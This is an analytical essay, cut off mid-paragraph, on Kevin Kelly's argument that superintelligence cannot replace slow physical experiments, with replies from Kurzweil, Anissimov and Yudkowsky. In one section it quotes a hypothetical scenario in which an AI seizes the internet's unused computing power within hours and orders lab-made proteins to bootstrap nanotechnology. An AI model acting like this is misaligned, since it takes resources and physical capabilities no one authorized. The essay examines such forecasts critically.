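# Thinkism: Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence cannot replace experiments

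## The prediction Kelly was answering

Thinkism is the belief that greater intelligence can solve problems without new experiments. The American writer Kevin Kelly coined the word as a criticism in *Thinkism*, a September 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. A group of writers on artificial intelligence expected a machine smarter than any human to cure disease and end aging within a few years of its arrival, and some of them thought the decisive steps would take days. Kelly answered that such problems need slow physical experiments as well as thought.

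Kelly was the founding executive editor of the technology magazine Wired. In *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life* (2007), he used the name "technium" for technology as one whole system, which he considered a dominant force in culture. In the 2008 essay, he saw nothing in nature that would prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one. He bet that it would come from Google, quite possibly before 2045, but he disputed how fast its effects would follow. A few months later, in *A New Kind of Mind* (2009), he wrote that a cheap artificial mind able to improve itself would disrupt life hundreds of times more than electricity had.

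### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The wiki entry on the term by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quotes much the same definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave it in 1997. Bostrom's definition explicitly includes scientific creativity, so a superintelligence would have to be a better scientist than any living one, at least in the part of science that consists of thinking.

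In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, with each generation building a better one faster. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarise his reasoning in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*: once machines are smart enough to make themselves smarter, they will spot improvements they could not see before and soon leave human intelligence far behind.

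The singularity is the predicted point after which machine-driven progress is too fast for humans to foresee. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the word in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought developments once expected to take a million years would probably come in the next century. He also cited a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes happen within hours.

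Kelly attacks the version in which the singularity is nearly instant. The arithmetic behind that version is short, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, gave it in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the people who design computers, and that AIs as capable as those people then take over the designing. Their first doubling takes two years. Now they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

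2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In theory, an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years, but only if every part of the work speeds up along with the designers. If each doubling also needs three months that no amount of thinking can shorten, say for building and testing new chips, then a hundred doublings take at least twenty-five years, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue.

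Those three months are calendar time, measured by the outside world however fast the thinker runs. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers shows how much calendar time and a machine's thinking time could differ. He imagines that his laboratory builds a human-level AI around noon on a Friday and that everyone leaves to celebrate without switching it off. He puts electronic speeds at roughly a million to 100 million times those of the brain. At the low end, one hour in the empty laboratory gives the machine about 114 years of thought, and at the high end about 11,400.

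### The scenario Kelly quotes

Kelly sets his example on 12 February 2045, when the world recognises a smarter-than-human AI on the web. He asks what happens the next day, and his own answer is "not much". He then quotes the answer he says believers in the singularity would give.

Within hours the AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet. A few hours later it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does, so a designer who can predict the folding can create chains that fold into useful parts. (The AI system AlphaFold later solved much of the prediction problem for natural proteins.) The AI then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make peptides (short chains of amino acids) for online customers. A courier delivers the orders two days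 later. Once mixed, the proteins assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound and can build more advanced nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery).

Synthesis and delivery take up nearly all the calendar time in the story. No batch of proteins misfolds, and no unexpected result from the first order forces the AI to send a second.

Kelly credits the passage to "Singularitans" and names no author. Its ideas were familiar from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit founded in July 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had proposed an institution of this kind, and Yudkowsky became the institute's best-known thinker. By 2008 he had said publicly that he expected a superintelligence to solve protein folding. He also argued that a fast mind with molecular nanotechnology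 would be able to reprogram living cells, and that cures for cancer, diabetes and obesity would follow as special cases. This is why the Singularitans' story starts with proteins and a nanodevice and only then turns to medicine.

The other text Kelly quotes, an essay called "Why Work Toward the Singularity", has a clearer origin. Kelly quotes its remark that even humans could probably solve certain difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them, and he says the essay "lets slip" the assumption he wants to attack. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, identifies the essay as a Singularity Institute article, and LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists it among Yudkowsky's writings.

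A long extract in Technology Liberation Front's *singularity summit 09* (2009) describes the essay's method. The argument is that nobody can set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do, because any limit might have a simple workaround that humans are not clever enough to see. People can still reason about lower limits. If they can see how more or faster thinking of the human kind would solve a problem, a smarter mind could probably solve it too, perhaps by another route. The remark about hundreds of years follows the same pattern. But the rule applies only to problems that more thinking would solve, and it gives no way to identify them. Kelly disputes that aging is one of them.

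Others doubted the fast scenario at the same time for different reasons. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Robin Hanson, an economist, cited Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so he doubted that a small group of machines would race ahead at all. Kelly, by contrast, was willing to suppose that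 the smarter-than-human machine had arrived, and asked what it could get done.

### Kurzweil's plan to live until 2045

The date in Kelly's example is the ninety-seventh birthday of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the idea of the singularity. Kurzweil (2006) defined it as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly alters human life. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) records two predictions he has made repeatedly: by 2029 an AI will be able to do anything a human can, and by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his past forecasts 86 percent accurate, but some independent estimates were much lower.

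Kurzweil's forecast included medicine from the start. In *Reinventing humanity* he described three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that biology runs on information, and that people who understand that information can reprogram it well enough to eliminate nearly all disease and radically extend life.

For Kurzweil this was also a personal plan. Born in 1948, he needed to live long enough for the new medicine to exist. With the physician Terry Grossman, he had written a health book subtitled "Live Long Enough to Live Forever". Kelly, who says he greatly admires Kurzweil, reports that Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day to reach 2045, and calls this "the bridge to the bridge". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the same regimen and aim in *The Singularity Is Far*.

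Aging is Kelly's main example because Kurzweil's plan depends on a treatment arriving while he is still alive. If an AI appears in 2045 and works out a treatment within a few years, Kurzweil may live to receive it. If the treatment needs twenty years of experiments after the AI appears, he would have to reach 117, relying on the pills for much longer than he had planned.

Kelly's opening combines two different predictions. The timetable of hours and days comes from the Singularity Institute circle's predictions about self-improving AI. The birthday and the year 2045 come from Kurzweil, who wrote of a period of change and had told Kelly so directly.

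### The exchange of 2006

Two years before *Thinkism*, Kelly had criticised Kurzweil's book for its use of exponential curves in "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006) replied that May in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* and conceded part of Kelly's argument.

A quantity that doubles every year has no point where ordinary growth becomes explosive, because shifting its curve by one year and halving the height gives the same curve. Kurzweil agreed that the curve is smooth and that the singularity "is not a discrete event", but he maintained that the consequences are uneven. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then to 40,000, a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20 million and then to 40 million. The growth looked identical on a logarithmic plot, but these doublings changed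 the world.

Kelly and Kurzweil also argued over a chart of major steps in biological and technological evolution, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its line into the future, and Kelly cited the extension. Kurzweil called it "utterly invalid", for the same reasons Kelly had given. He wrote that a straight line can be extrapolated only if the time axis is linear and the technologies that sustain the growth do not run out. The present lies infinitely far along a logarithmic scale of years before the present, so the steps on such a chart would crowd toward "now" whatever year it was made.

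Kurzweil said that by "singularity" he meant the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. Nothing need be infinite there, whereas a mathematical singularity is a point where a function goes to infinity. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* reproduced a definition in which the Singularity Institute instead compared the event to the centre of a black hole, where physics breaks down.

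Kurzweil's 2006 reply also discusses how much computing a brain requires, which he put at 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, and how soon scientists would reverse-engineer it. It does not discuss experiments, so it does not answer Kelly's 2008 argument. Kelly did reuse a phrase from his older essay at the end of *Thinkism*, where he writes that the singularity will be "always 'near' but never arriving".

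### What an experiment adds to observation

An experimenter changes one thing, keeps everything else as equal as she can, and looks at what follows, while an observer only records what happens. Isolating one cause lets the experimenter distinguish it from things that merely tend to occur with it.

One of Kelly's examples shows the difference between observation and experiment. Telomeres are the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, and they shorten as cells divide. Old people tend to have shorter telomeres than young people. Shortening could cause aging, or it could be a by-product of aging, like grey hair, and the observation fits both explanations equally well. An experimenter could take a few hundred similar mice, lengthen the telomeres of half of them, chosen at random, and see which half lives longer. Random selection spreads every other difference between the mice, known or unknown,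 roughly evenly over the two groups.

*Think Twice* disputes most of Kelly's conclusions but agrees with him that direct observation can reveal only facts such as the cellular structure of life or the features of the Moon's surface. Learning how metabolism works, or what lies beneath the Moon's surface, takes experiments and trial and error.

The mice also show where calendar time comes in. A laboratory mouse lives two to three years, and a study of its lifespan lasts about as long. Experimenters can run many such studies side by side, and a thousand of them take hardly longer than one. It is different when the second study depends on what the first one found. A serial step is an experiment that cannot start until the result of an earlier one is known. For a chain of such steps,

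total time = thinking time + duration of step 1 + duration of step 2 + …

A faster mind can cut thinking time to almost nothing, but speed alone doesn't shorten the experiments. Three mouse studies in series take six to nine years even if planning them takes no time. In that period, Kuipers's machine, at the slower of its two speeds, would do the equivalent of millions of years of thinking. A cleverer mind might still find a way to use fewer or shorter experiments. Kelly expected that ending death would take "many generations of experiments on living organisms".

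## Kelly's argument and the first full reply

Kelly posted *Thinkism* on The Technium on 29 September 2008. He traced the forecast of instant progress to "a confusion between intelligence and work", and his case against it has four premises:

1. The forecast assumes that thinking alone solves problems.
2. Existing data are too few to explain how cells age or to yield working nuclear fusion, however intelligent the mind that studies them.
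3. The missing data must come from physical experiments. Computer simulations cannot take their place, because people would have to test the simulations against the real thing.
4. Those experiments run at the pace of cells, animals and machines, and faster thinking does not hurry them.

He concluded that there would be no instant discoveries "the minute, hour, day or year" a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

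Kelly also mentioned a separate complaint, the Maes-Garreau effect, but set it aside. This is his name for forecasters' tendency to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before they die. It might explain why Kurzweil chose 2045, but it has no bearing on what an AI could do once it existed.

### The premises and their examples

Premise 1 describes the people Kelly opposed, but it doesn't quite fit the story he quotes, because laboratories in that story have to make the proteins. The story's writer assumed that the AI would think well enough to get everything right in one round. This is a milder form of thinkism, the belief that intelligence can cut the number of experiments to almost none, and Kelly's other premises have to refute it too.

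Kelly's argument depends mostly on premise 2. In the essay, published on The Technium, he wrote that no intelligence, "no matter how super duper", could work out the human body by reading all the scientific literature and contemplating it. This is a claim about every possible mind, but he supports it by saying that "we don't have enough proper data", which could just mean that human scientists cannot yet find the answer in the data they have.

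His telomere example shows the gap between the two claims. Observation alone can't settle whether telomere shortening causes aging, but by 2008 researchers had also published experiments, including some on mice bred without telomerase, the enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Kelly would have to show that the observations and experiments together still leave the question open, and he doesn't try to.

The fusion example is weaker. Kelly wrote that no AI could think about all past and current nuclear fission experiments and produce working fusion in a day. Fission splits heavy atomic nuclei, while fusion joins light ones, so he asks the machine to derive one process mainly from records of the other. By 2008 physicists also had half a century of fusion experiments to study, which a fair test would include. The one-day limit also makes the claim trivially true, since nobody can build a reactor in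 a day even from perfect drawings.

The particle collider is his best example for premise 3. He wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn "nothing new" about subatomic particles without a collider. "Nothing" is too strong, because a smarter physicist might notice something new in the records of past collisions. But there are no records of events that occur only at energies no machine has reached.

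Collider and cell experiments are slow for different reasons. A collider takes years to build but then produces collisions very quickly, whereas a biologist can set up a dish of cells in an afternoon but then has to wait for them. An AI with money, robots and good designs might build a collider faster, but those resources would not make a cell divide any sooner. Kelly's remark that a cell's slow metabolism "cannot be sped up" therefore applies only to the time spent waiting for cells, not to the time spent building equipment.

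### From "not instantly" to "not in your lifetime"

If the four premises are true, the timetable of hours and days fails, because a single unexpected result that called for a month-long experiment would break it. But Kelly's opening claim that readers need not worry about the singularity "in your lifetime" doesn't follow from them. He wrote that experiments on living things take years, or months, or at least days, and the forecast depends on which of these is typical.

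Take a reader who was 20 when the essay appeared and who will live to 85. On Kurzweil's ninety-seventh birthday in 2045 she is 57 and has 28 years left. That is room for nine mouse studies of three years each in series, or for 336 serial steps of a month, or for more than 10,000 steps of a day. Kelly's four premises give neither the number of steps nor their length. To reach his opening sentence he needs another:

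5. The shortest chain of serial steps that leads to the result takes longer than his readers have left to live.

Kelly comes closest to stating the fifth premise near the end, when he mentions many generations of experiments, but he gives no figures. The premise needs a separate defence for each problem. It is plausible for research on aging, because aging takes decades. It is much less plausible for the early stages of developing an antibiotic, since many bacteria divide in under an hour and a laboratory can see overnight whether a compound kills them.

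Kelly also conceded that he had "no doubt" a super AI could speed up science, which counts against his opening. He hoped that the rate of discovery would be "significantly accelerated", and he expected the machine to ask questions no human would ask. If the acceleration were tenfold, a century of research would take ten years, and the 57-year-old in the example would live to see the results. Kelly didn't say how large the acceleration would be, and without that figure nobody can derive a date from his premises.

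At the end of the essay, Kelly tells readers to relax. He predicts that the singularity will keep retreating, and that people will one day realise it has already happened. AI will have arrived without instantly bringing personal nanotechnology, brain upgrades or immortality, but it will have brought other benefits that nobody foresaw. These two predictions are compatible only if the singularity that never arrives is the sudden one that believers expect. The advice to relax also assumes that an AI could do harm no faster than it could do good. Kelly gives no reason to think so, and an AI might do great damage with knowledge that people already have.

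### Kelly's later versions

Kelly restated the argument at least twice. The shorter restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, is an undated post on his blog, The Technium. The blog's internal numbering suggests that he added it between November 2021 and November 2025, but he may have written it earlier. Several of its sentences follow his 2008 wording, and its joke about guys who believe in thinking because they like to think also appears in his 2017 essay.

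In this version Kelly attacked IQ as well as armchair science. He wrote that the most imaginative scientists often succeed where the smartest fail, and that the most persistent sometimes win because they repeat an experiment until it works. He thought intelligence would soon be a commodity that anyone could buy in quantity, but that to be useful it had to be combined with imagination, perseverance, intuition, data, experience and context, which humans could supply.

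The longer list makes the argument broader but easier to attack. Data and experience come from outside the mind, so a machine without access to the world would lack them however clever it was, but imagination and intuition are parts of thinking. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has scientific creativity by definition, so Kelly cannot say it would lack creativity. There is also little reason to think that a machine that never gets tired would lack persistence. If a super AI needs human help, it must be for data, experience and context.

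Kelly's 2017 essay was the most ambitious version of his argument. According to *Articles*, his list of his published work, the online magazine Backchannel ran it on 25 April 2017. Two days later he posted it on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He rejected five assumptions behind the expectation of a superhuman AI. The fifth, thinkism, is that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

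In 2008 Kelly had granted his opponents their smarter-than-human machine. With the first four rejections, in 2017, he withdrew that concession. He called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, yet nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. He also asked why the limit of intelligence should lie far above the human level. Anyone who accepts these points has less need of the argument about experiments, but that argument doesn't depend on them, since it applies even to a machine that is better at every kind of thinking.

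Kelly also strengthened the old argument in three places. In 2008 he had written that experiments yield tons of data. One of his changes was to add that the data are contradictory and so require further experiments. This gives a reason, missing from the first version, to expect that experiments must be done one after another.

His second addition was that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. One that left nothing out would run slower than reality, he argued, so a complete simulation of every molecule in a human body "would not run as fast as a human body". He acknowledged that simplified models could still pick out the most promising paths.

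Kelly then applied the argument to the intelligence explosion itself. He wrote that thinking hard about intelligence may not be enough to produce a higher intelligence, because inventing new kinds of minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. If he was right, the need for experiments would slow both the arrival of superintelligence and its later work. Kelly had asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each added level takes an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of the algorithms. Kelly took this to mean that the effort put into AI was growing exponentially without producing exponential results.

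He also softened his tone. In 2008 he said discoveries would "hopefully" be significantly accelerated, and in 2017 he said they "certainly" would be. He admitted that he could be wrong about all five claims, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity was more than zero, though he thought it highly unlikely. The 2017 version is easier to defend because he did not repeat the promise about his readers' lifetimes. He concluded that even a vastly powerful intelligence "doesn't mean instant progress".

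Kelly has not withdrawn the original. The 2008 post was last edited in November 2025, and it still opens with the promise about the reader's lifetime. In September 2026 he discussed the singularity on the Futurology podcast, a conversation his interviewer described in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026). Kelly said that a singularity is visible only in retrospect. He suggested that language was one, and that no caveman knew it at the time. He also said that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before takeoff, so the AI singularity will always seem about to happen. He found it "kind of silly" to expect either heaven on earth or extinction with nothing in between. These remarks return to his 2006 quarrel with Kurzweil over the shape of the curve, and they don't depend on how long experiments take.

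Early reactions to the argument were brief. The blogger Porcino, in *Kevin Kelly on Thinkism*, agreed that a super-smart AI could not take over the world just by thinking, and added that the idea made no sense in terms of energy either. He compared singularity research with neural networks, then an unfashionable branch of AI whose best ideas, he said, became respectable only after people renamed them. The 2017 essay reached more people. Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult* called it "widely-shared", though Kelly co-founded Long Now. In Boing Boing's forum thread *Kevin Kelly* (2017), one commenter objected that Kurzweil makes the same arguments in his writings.

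### Anissimov and the inventions that came late

Michael Anissimov, who had worked for the Singularity Institute, wrote a much longer answer, *Think Twice*, which a blog reposted on 31 January 2013. He quotes a long passage from a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, so he probably wrote the reply in 2012 or January 2013. He reduced the dispute to two questions: how hard it is for a given mind to get from given data to a given conclusion, and whether anyone can run experiments faster than humans are used to. The first question challenges Kelly's premise 2, and the second mainly challenges premise 4.

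On the first question, Anissimov held that every conclusion requires some minimum of information, and that a more intelligent mind can manage with less. Yudkowsky had already made a bolder argument about how little evidence a superintelligence would need. Anissimov relied largely on history, listing inventions for which, in his view, all the pieces had been available for centuries before anyone put them together.

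The hot-air balloon is his best example. He wrote that the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had all the technology they needed to make one, yet the first historic flight was in 1783. A balloon needs a large, light bag and a fire, and anyone can see that smoke rises. Materials may still have played a part. The Montgolfier brothers, who built the 1783 balloon, came from a papermaking family and lined the cloth with paper, which the Romans didn't have. But tightly woven linen might have worked, and quite possibly nobody had thought of making a balloon.

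Anissimov's inoculation example has a problem with dates. He cited an Indian text of the "8th century" that described smallpox inoculation, but dated the knowledge to about 750 BC and asked why vaccination took another 2,550 years, until 1796. If the text is from the eighth century AD, the gap is about a thousand years. He also suggested that people may have had to learn about cells first, a discovery he dated to 1665. That suggestion supports Kelly's argument, because people discovered cells with the microscope, so a brilliant physician in eighth-century India would have lacked the observation as well as the idea.

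Anissimov noted that lenses are at least 2,700 years old, citing one found in the Assyrian palace of Nimrud, and that they were widespread by 1280. He asked why microscopes then took almost 500 years to reveal cells, though his own dates give 385. Seeing a cell takes a much better lens than magnifying an inscription does, and making one required better glass, better grinding and customers who would pay for both. The history of the telescope suggests that such conditions mattered. Two Dutchmen applied for patents on it within weeks of each other in 1608, which would be a strange coincidence if the invention had depended on one rare genius, but less strange if the spectacle trade had recently made good lenses common.

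His last case is the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about 100 BC with some thirty bronze gears that displayed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Nothing of similar complexity followed for more than 1,400 years. Anissimov considered two explanations, a lack of ingenuity and the lack of a large and stable enough civilisation, and admitted the answer was unknown. The Greeks who built the mechanism plainly had the ingenuity, but their successors lacked a way to keep the craft alive, such as workshops, apprentices and buyers. The case is therefore evidence about institutions and demand, and hardly bears on intelligence.

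The cases show that people sometimes leave useful ideas unused for a very long time. A superintelligence would presumably find more of them, perhaps many more, but the cases don't show that a cure for aging is among them. Anissimov chose inventions that eventually appeared and whose ingredients look old in hindsight, which excluded problems that needed new data. Most of the inventions were also devices that put known effects to a new use, whereas to explain aging, biologists have to identify causes they do not yet know.

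Anissimov's second historical argument was about the scientific method. Francis Bacon set out his version in 1620, and the Industrial Revolution was well under way by 1780. Anissimov thought that the ancient Greeks could have industrialised within a century or two if they had had the same method, and that better thinkers might find other principles as powerful. A better method does get more out of each observation. But much of what Bacon recommended was performing experiments, so the rapid progress after 1620 is poor evidence that people can do without them.

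Anissimov also cited studies of how people recognise faces. In one, half the respondents identified Napoleon from a picture of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits of information. They all already knew his face from many other pictures, so they only had to use the pixels to pick it out from the faces they remembered. In principle, 33 bits are enough to pick out one person among eight billion if the viewer already knows all eight billion faces. The telomere question is difficult for a different reason. Its two possible answers are well known, and one bit of information, whether the treated or the untreated mice lived longer, would decide between them. Other kinds of data might never supply that bit, even in large amounts.

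### Four ways to speed up experiments

Anissimov addressed his second question with the example of the Second World War. Within six years, he wrote, people invented radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, although experiments ran no faster than in peacetime. He guessed that innovation was three to four times faster than before the war, and he credited money, more scientists, harder work and the company of other brilliant people. An AI could have all of these, since it could copy itself thousands of times and would never tire. His list of inventions is generous, because working radar and jet engines existed before the war. Kelly had also already granted that sort of acceleration.

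He then named four ways to accelerate experimentation. Only the first, running each experiment faster, directly challenges premise 4. Anissimov suggested that chemists could build networks of reactions that imitate the processes in a cell but run more quickly. He also proposed shrinking the apparatus. A physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber and finish thousands of trials in the time one fall from the Tower of Pisa would take. Shrinking works for falling objects because a short fall takes less time than a long one. But cells are already small, and a smaller laboratory would not speed up their metabolism. Kelly's premise 3 applies to the artificial networks, since someone would have to compare them with living cells before trusting them.

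The second way is to get more out of each experiment. Anissimov argued that with better sensors, ten cells could yield what now takes a million. This does not change the pace of a cell, so it does not contradict premise 4. But it reduces the amount of experimental work, which makes the unstated fifth premise less likely to hold. It also weakens premise 2 a little, because more precise measurements would close the gap in the data sooner.

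The third is running experiments in parallel. Anissimov described a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each, and measures how each one's effect changes with dose. He imagined warehouses of such machines running hundreds of millions of experiments. This weakens the fifth premise only where experimenters can replace a series of tests with many simultaneous ones, because steps that must happen in sequence still take as long as before.

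The fourth is to choose better experiments, and here intelligence matters most. Anissimov thought that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. This would save 99 percent of the calendar time if the experiments had to run one after another, but mostly money if they could all run at once. He gave no example of better choices reducing the number by a factor of anything like a hundred, though the idea is reasonable and Kelly did not argue against it in 2008.

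Anissimov also questioned how much anyone needs to know to extend life. Doctors might not have to understand the cell completely if they could repair its damage and clear out its chemical waste faster than these build up, and he thought current biology might already be enough to develop such repairs. This is a good objection to premise 2, since Kelly had assumed that aging must be explained before it can be cured. It doesn't refute premise 4, because someone would still have to try the repairs on animals and people and wait to see whether they lived longer.

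Parts of the reply address claims Kelly did not make. Anissimov attributed to him the view that minds running ten million times faster would have a negligible effect on science, but Kelly had said he had no doubt that a super AI would accelerate it. Anissimov also argued that "squirrel time" means little to humans because they get more done than squirrels and understand far more, and that human calendar time might mean as little to a superintelligence. But a biologist testing whether a drug makes squirrels live longer has to wait for the squirrels to age, because her greater intelligence does not speed up their aging.

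The two men largely agreed on premise 3. Anissimov wrote that real experiments would be necessary to verify models, and he expected the machines to run only the verified parts at millions of times normal speed. He was also cautious about immortality, saying that nobody knows whether it would be hard for a superintelligence and that a person might start from a probability of, say, 10 percent and revise it as evidence came in. But a few pages later he predicted that superintelligences would "quickly dissolve" the difficulties of biology and might work on a timescale of microseconds instead of months. His four methods are reasons to expect fewer and shorter experiments, but they do not support so strong a claim. Neither he nor Kelly estimated how many experiments would remain.

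## How much existing data can reveal in principle

Anissimov held that a more intelligent mind needs less evidence, but he didn't say how much less. Yudkowsky had given the most ambitious answer in *That Alien Message*, a short story with commentary published in May 2008, four months before Kelly's essay. He argued that even Einstein used what he saw vastly less efficiently than is possible. If so, existing observations and experimental results may hold far more than scientists have found in them, and Kelly's premise 2 is true only of human readers.

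### A planet of Einsteins

The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by today's scale and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change. Every second, one star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and the timing is regular only as seen from Earth. Astronomers record the sequence, which gives them one bit of data per second.

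Within five hours they notice that the sequence nearly repeats itself after 16,384 bits. They work out that the bits form groups of 32, with 512 groups to a row. After 256 rows the flickering stops. The message has 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, and takes seven weeks to arrive.

The planet's scientists then think about it for ten years, and two theories survive. The grid is either a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed local rule. The scientists distrust theories fitted to the whole message, so they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

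When the stars flicker again, the first 128 bits rule out the leading cellular automaton theories. The objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly, and physicists start to work out the laws of their motion. After a third picture, ten years later, the physicists have to make major changes to those laws. The fourth picture adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

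Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that watches the world through a webcam and reasons by Bayes's rule, adjusting the probabilities of many hypotheses as evidence arrives. He wrote that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. It might not rank the theory first, but the theory would be "under direct consideration" alongside Newton's. Yudkowsky's reasons were that the laws of physics are not very complicated and that mathematicians had invented the geometry Einstein used before he needed it.

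The story is limited as evidence because its author was free to make the alien physics simple enough to guess. It also partly favours Kelly, since a planet of geniuses could not choose between the two theories in ten years of thought, but could do so at once after receiving 128 new bits. But the scientists never experiment on the stars. They succeed by waiting for more observations, and their earlier thinking lets them use each new picture almost immediately.

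### The limit Yudkowsky accepts

Yudkowsky agreed that a finite amount of data supports only a finite amount of deduction. One more bit, he wrote, cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that hypotheses with a share p of the probability predict a 1, and that the rest predict a 0. If a 1 arrives, the observer discards the share 1 − p, and if a 0 arrives, she discards the share p. On average she discards

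p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half, and then equals one half.

Suppose there are a million equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. A perfectly chosen bit leaves 500,000 of them, and the next leaves 250,000. Singling out the true hypothesis takes at least 20 well-chosen bits, because 19 bits can distinguish only 2^19 = 524,288 possibilities, while 20 can distinguish 1,048,576. A badly chosen bit usually eliminates far fewer hypotheses. For example, an observer who asks only "Is it hypothesis number seven?" will almost certainly get the answer "no", which eliminates one candidate in a million.

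By this count, half a megabyte of data is enough in principle to single out one hypothesis among 2^4,194,304, a number with more than a million digits. Yudkowsky complained that when people hear there is a limit, they assume it must be near the human level. He compared this to expecting a flame-retardant suit to protect against a supernova because a supernova's power is limited. However, the count holds only if every bit bears on the question. Yudkowsky noted that repeated bits add nothing, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with.

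To describe a learner that would reach the limit, he used Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It works in four steps:

1. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data.
2. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simple explanations count for more.
3. Strike out every program whose output contradicts the data so far.
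4. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs that remain.

If the data so far are 01010101, a short program that prints "01" forever fits them, and so does a longer one that prints "01" four times and then only zeros. If the second program is ten bits longer, it starts with 1,024 times less weight. The ideal learner therefore expects the pattern to continue, but it doesn't rule out the alternative until the next bits arrive.

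No computer can carry out the procedure. There are infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without printing the next bit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A machine carrying out step 3 would therefore be waiting for some programs without knowing whether they would ever print the next bit. It could get closer to the ideal by running more programs for longer, but it would have no general way to know how close it was. Solomonoff induction gives an upper limit on learning, and any real superintelligence would fall below it by an unknown amount. Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to say no mind will ever come remotely close to using its evidence efficiently, but didn't trust himself to set such limits.

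### What the falling apple leaves open

In 2023 the blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, published a detailed reply to the claim about the apple. He took the claim to mean that three frames would give a superintelligence good reason to believe in Newtonian gravity, and that an apple and a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. This reading is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, which was that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, not that it would believe it.

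titotal granted that the first few frames would teach such a mind a great deal. From two pictures of a slightly rotated apple it might infer solid objects in three dimensions, and from three it might infer acceleration. But the returns shrink quickly. Once the apple's constant acceleration is clear, the two-thousandth frame contains almost nothing new. He compared an expensive camera with a cheap one when both have the lens cap on: the expensive one records many more pixels and no more information about the room.

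Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other. A video of two falling apples shows nothing of the kind, because both apples accelerate downward and neither visibly approaches the other. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres towards the other, which is hundreds of times less than the wavelength of visible light. Three frames of an ordinary webcam span about a fifteenth of a second. In that time the attraction moves each apple by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom, while the Earth's pull moves it two centimetres. titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but a webcam could not detect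 the attraction even at the corrected value.

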